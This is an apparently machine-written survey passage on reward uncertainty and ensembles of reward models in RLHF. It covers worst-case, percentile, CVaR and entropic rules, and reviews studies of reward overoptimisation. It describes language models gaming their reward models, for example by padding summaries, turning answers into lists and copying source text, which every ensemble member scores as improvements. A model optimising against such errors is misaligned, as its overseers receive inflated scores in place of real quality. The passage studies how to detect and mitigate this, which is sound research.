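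A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's reliability can also change which policy a rule chooses. Suppose red terrain is either harmless or harmful, with equal prior probability. Crossing it returns 2 if it is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, and a detour returns 0 either way. The agent watches a demonstrator cross once. If the demonstrator's reliability β is 1, the probability that the terrain is harmful falls to 11.9%, and all three rules choose the detour at ε = 5%. If the agent wrongly assumes that β is 2, the probability falls to 1.8%. The percentile of crossing then rises from −2 to 2 and its CVaR from −2 to 0.56, so both rules choose to cross. The minimum over 200 samples is still −2 with 97% probability, so the worst-case rule would probably still choose the detour.

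The minimum works best in this example because it accounts for any reward that appears on the list even once. It no longer protects the agent if the demonstrator's mistake is systematic. If a demonstrator crosses five times out of habit, an agent with β = 2 treats the crossings as five independent pieces of evidence, and the harmful reward's probability falls to about two in a billion. More demonstrations of this kind concentrate the posterior further on the wrong reward.

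CVaR does give some protection against wrong probabilities, because it is a worst case over reweighted samples. If a policy's CVaR over the sampled distribution is y, its expected return is at least y under any other distribution that gives no set of rewards more than 1/ε times its original probability. At ε = 5%, this guarantee holds even if the posterior understates the probability of a group of rewards by a factor of 20. The minimum gives the same guarantee for any reweighting of the sampled rewards. If y is instead the policy's ε-percentile return and probabilities grow by at most a factor of c, the return falls below y with probability at most cε, but it can then be arbitrarily low.

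### A distribution that leaves out the true reward

Reweighting the sampled reward functions can't help if the distribution they come from gives the true reward no weight. In Lavaland, for instance, whenever the classifier mistook a lava cell for the target, every sampled reward function scored that cell as the target. None of the three rules would have steered the agent away from it, however many samples it drew and whatever tail level it used.

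If the distribution omits the true reward but includes one close to it, subtracting a margin can make up for the omission. Suppose some reward in the distribution's range differs from the true one by at most η in every state and action. A policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most η/(1 − γ), which is 1 for η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The policy's worst-case return over the whole range, minus this margin, is therefore no higher than its true return. The minimum over the sampled rewards, minus the same margin, may be higher than the true return, because the agent may not have drawn the nearby reward.

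Alternatively, the designer can assign a probability to the true reward lying outside the family. If that probability is 10%, a claim that the return falls short at most 5% of the time weakens to 0.9 · 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. For the minimum, more samples can reduce the first term, but the bound never drops below 10%. The omission weakens the CVaR guarantee most, because the omitted 10% could fill the whole 5% tail. The true CVaR is then only guaranteed to be at least the lowest return that the policy could possibly get.

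### Reward models as samples

Language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback provide a practical test. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. It is usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another rises with the difference in their scores, much as an approximately rational expert tends to choose better actions. The language model is the policy, and it learns to produce high-scoring responses. Its scores often keep rising after the real quality of its responses has begun to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

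An ensemble of reward models gives a finite list of rewards, but that list is usually a poor substitute for a posterior sample. The members are typically copies of one pretrained network, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Their spread reflects random variation in training and leaves out reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well but that this training procedure never finds. Any mislabelled comparison also pushes all the members toward the same error.

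A small ensemble can miss the lower tail even if its members are independent draws from a correct posterior. With five models, all five would lie above the 5% quantile 77% of the time, and on average a sixth of rewards drawn from that posterior would fall below the lowest of the five. The three rules also give the same result at the 5% level with so few models, because each returns the lowest value.

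### Early success with five models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of such ensembles in language models, and its results were encouraging. It replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses. One version of the experiment reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from these labels. The five members of an ensemble differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

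Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the five scores for a response: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used each combined score in best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses (up to 12,500) and keeps the one with the highest score. They also used each in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the language model itself in small steps.

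In best-of-n sampling, all three ways of combining the reward models (mean, minimum and variance-penalised mean) improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the mean led to overoptimisation, but optimising either of the other two scores did not. In PPO, those two scores reduced overoptimisation on their own, and prevented it when combined with a small penalty, weighted 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to prevent it, which significantly reduced performance.

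Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 as PPO maximised their mean, which suggests that the policy was exploiting members that overrated its responses. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Performance improved noticeably from three ensemble members to four, but usually little from four to five. Five members may still miss the tail. For independent normal scores, the minimum averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.03 with four and 1.16 with five, so the test covered a narrow range of caution. The plateau also doesn't rule out an error that every member shares.

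### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors by varying an earlier stage of training. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained each network as a reward model five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data.

The models diverged on responses that an optimiser had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored them 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. An ensemble that shares its pretraining would therefore have detected less than half of the overstatement that a more varied one detected.

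They also compared several ways of combining five scores, including the median, which is the empirical percentile at ε = 50%. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting model. The selected response was the best of 64 for summaries and of 32 for a helpful assistant.

| Combined score | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining |
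|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model scored 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on the assistant task. The minimum scored higher than the single model but lower than the mean in every column of the results table, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall. With their smallest models, though, it did slightly better than the mean on summaries. The larger reward model used for evaluation was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed some of the same errors. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more overoptimisation in policies trained by reinforcement learning.

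The arbitrary zero point also affects this comparison. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to its scores for each prompt. These constants can change how responses rank by their minimum or median score across models, but not by their mean. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

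Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that no way of combining the reward models' scores could fix. After training, about half of the assistant's responses were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such habits, and every reward model in the ensemble scored each one as an improvement.

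Each model's score for a response can be written as the true value, plus an error that all members of the ensemble share, plus an error of its own. Averaging more models removes the individual errors, and taking the minimum penalises their spread, but neither removes the shared error. If a language model picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses, and the shared errors are independent and standard normal across responses, the optimizer's curse means that even an unlimited ensemble's mean score will overrate the chosen response by 2.51 on average. Because all members share this error, their disagreement doesn't reveal it.

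Some later work still relies on disagreement between reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on one dataset and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. Their method lets the policy move further from its starting point where the variance is low. In a simulated choice between three responses, ignoring the variance gave a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and using it cut this to 0.15%. But they assume that the models' errors average to zero. A shared error breaks this assumption, and their method would then let the policy move furthest where the models agree on a wrong score.

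Another approach is to keep the policy close to responses like those in the reward model's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a response unsupported if it contains a step that a model of that training data would never produce in the same context. Their reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones, which is not far above chance. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues assign the lowest possible value to unsupported steps. Avoiding unfamiliar responses then no longer depends on drawing a sampled reward function that rates them low, but the policy also loses any good responses among them.

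### Separate data for each member

Training the members on different comparisons can make them more independent. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into L disjoint parts and train one language model on each, without a separate reward model. During generation, they favour responses whose lowest probability under any member is still high, which is again a worst case for each response.

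They prove that this avoids overoptimisation when the prompts and responses form a finite table and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The proof requires L to be at least 3.5 times the natural logarithm of |X||A|²/δ, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses. For 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and δ = 5%, that is 67 members. The error bound grows with L because each member is trained on less data, so the best L is the smallest that makes the combined estimate pessimistic.

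The experiments used far fewer members. Two were enough to prevent the decline for two models with 7 billion parameters, and three for one with 8 billion. In both of the smaller models, adding more members made the results worse. The theorem doesn't guarantee results this good, since it doesn't cover ensembles this small or language models of this kind. The results also show that an ensemble differs from a list of posterior samples, because adding a member changes the data all the others learn from, whereas drawing another sample leaves the posterior unchanged. If the annotators share a bias, every part of the data will contain it.

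### Disagreement between people

A single reward model can also output a distribution. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains one to predict 19 quantiles of a response's rating, from 5% to 95%. These quantiles describe aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement among raters, so the low ones differ from the percentile criterion even though they look similar. The distribution can be wide even when the ratings are fully known, for example when some raters are known to give a response 0 and the rest 10. It can also be narrow and wrong when nobody has rated a similar response.

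The model predicts quantiles for separate attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, and adds them up with weights. This sum is the quantile of the combined rating only if the attributes rise and fall together, which is doubtful when helpfulness and safety conflict. To train a cautious language model, Dorka averages an exponential utility over all 19 quantiles, which penalises low ratings more heavily, rather than maximising a low quantile. The resulting policy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25% than one trained on the mean, and a similar mean. However, Dorka used the same reward model to train and score the two policies, so any errors in its quantiles would have gone unnoticed.

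### One formula for the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one rule. Let p be the agent's distribution over the reward r for a response. An adversary replaces it with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but pays a price τ for each unit of divergence from p:

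score = min over Q of [ E_Q(r) + τ · KL(Q‖p) ] = −τ · log E_p[ exp(−r/τ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from p. The adversary's best Q weights each reward by p(r) · exp(−r/τ). Substituting this into the first expression gives the second, called the entropic risk measure. When τ is very large, the KL penalty keeps Q close to p and the score approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary shifts all the weight to the lowest reward and the score approaches the minimum. If p is normal, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, so the variance penalty assumes a normal distribution.

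For example, suppose four of five models score a response 1 and the other scores it −1.

| Price τ | Entropic score | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −3.40 |
| Near zero | −1.00 | Minus infinity |

The two agree well at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the variance penalty gives a score far below any model's. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's members could justify such a score.

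CVaR caps the adversary's weights instead of penalizing them as the entropic score does, which matters when losses have heavy tails. If a loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the 5% CVaR is −4, while the entropic score is minus infinity for any τ up to 1. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as an alternative when the tail is heavy.

Like CVaR, the entropic score is too high on average when estimated directly from samples. For the entropic score, this happens because the logarithm is concave. Suppose the reward is −1 with probability 20% and 1 otherwise. At τ = 1 the true score is 0.18, but the estimate from five independent draws averages 0.31. About a third of the time, all five draws are 1, so the estimate is 1 for any τ.

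For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty instead, but a variance estimated from five models is also imprecise. For normal samples, the estimate from K models has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for K = 5 and 10% for K = 201. These figures assume independent draws from the right distribution, so they don't include errors that the models share.

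Their argument is theoretical, with no experiments. They set τ equal to the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original language model, which leaves one less setting to tune, but they acknowledge that the two don't have to be equal. They also say the score is only as good as p. Standard preference data makes p harder to get right because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They recommend training on graded preferences with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

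An agent can also avoid sampling reward models altogether. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat only the last layer of a single reward model as uncertain. Its weights lie in an ellipsoid around their estimate, and the policy maximises its expected reward under the worst weights in that region, after subtracting the reward of some reference responses. If g is the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference, the worst case is

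ŵ·g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where ŵ is the estimated weight vector, M summarises the features in the training data and b sets the size of the region. This is the earlier formula for a Gaussian quantile, with b in place of z and M⁻¹ as the covariance matrix. A worst case over this region is therefore the same as a percentile under a Gaussian posterior. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

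The formula uses no samples, so it has no sampling error. But it takes the features from the rest of the network as given. If those features don't distinguish a useful list from a padded one, the formula will assign no uncertainty to the difference in their rewards.
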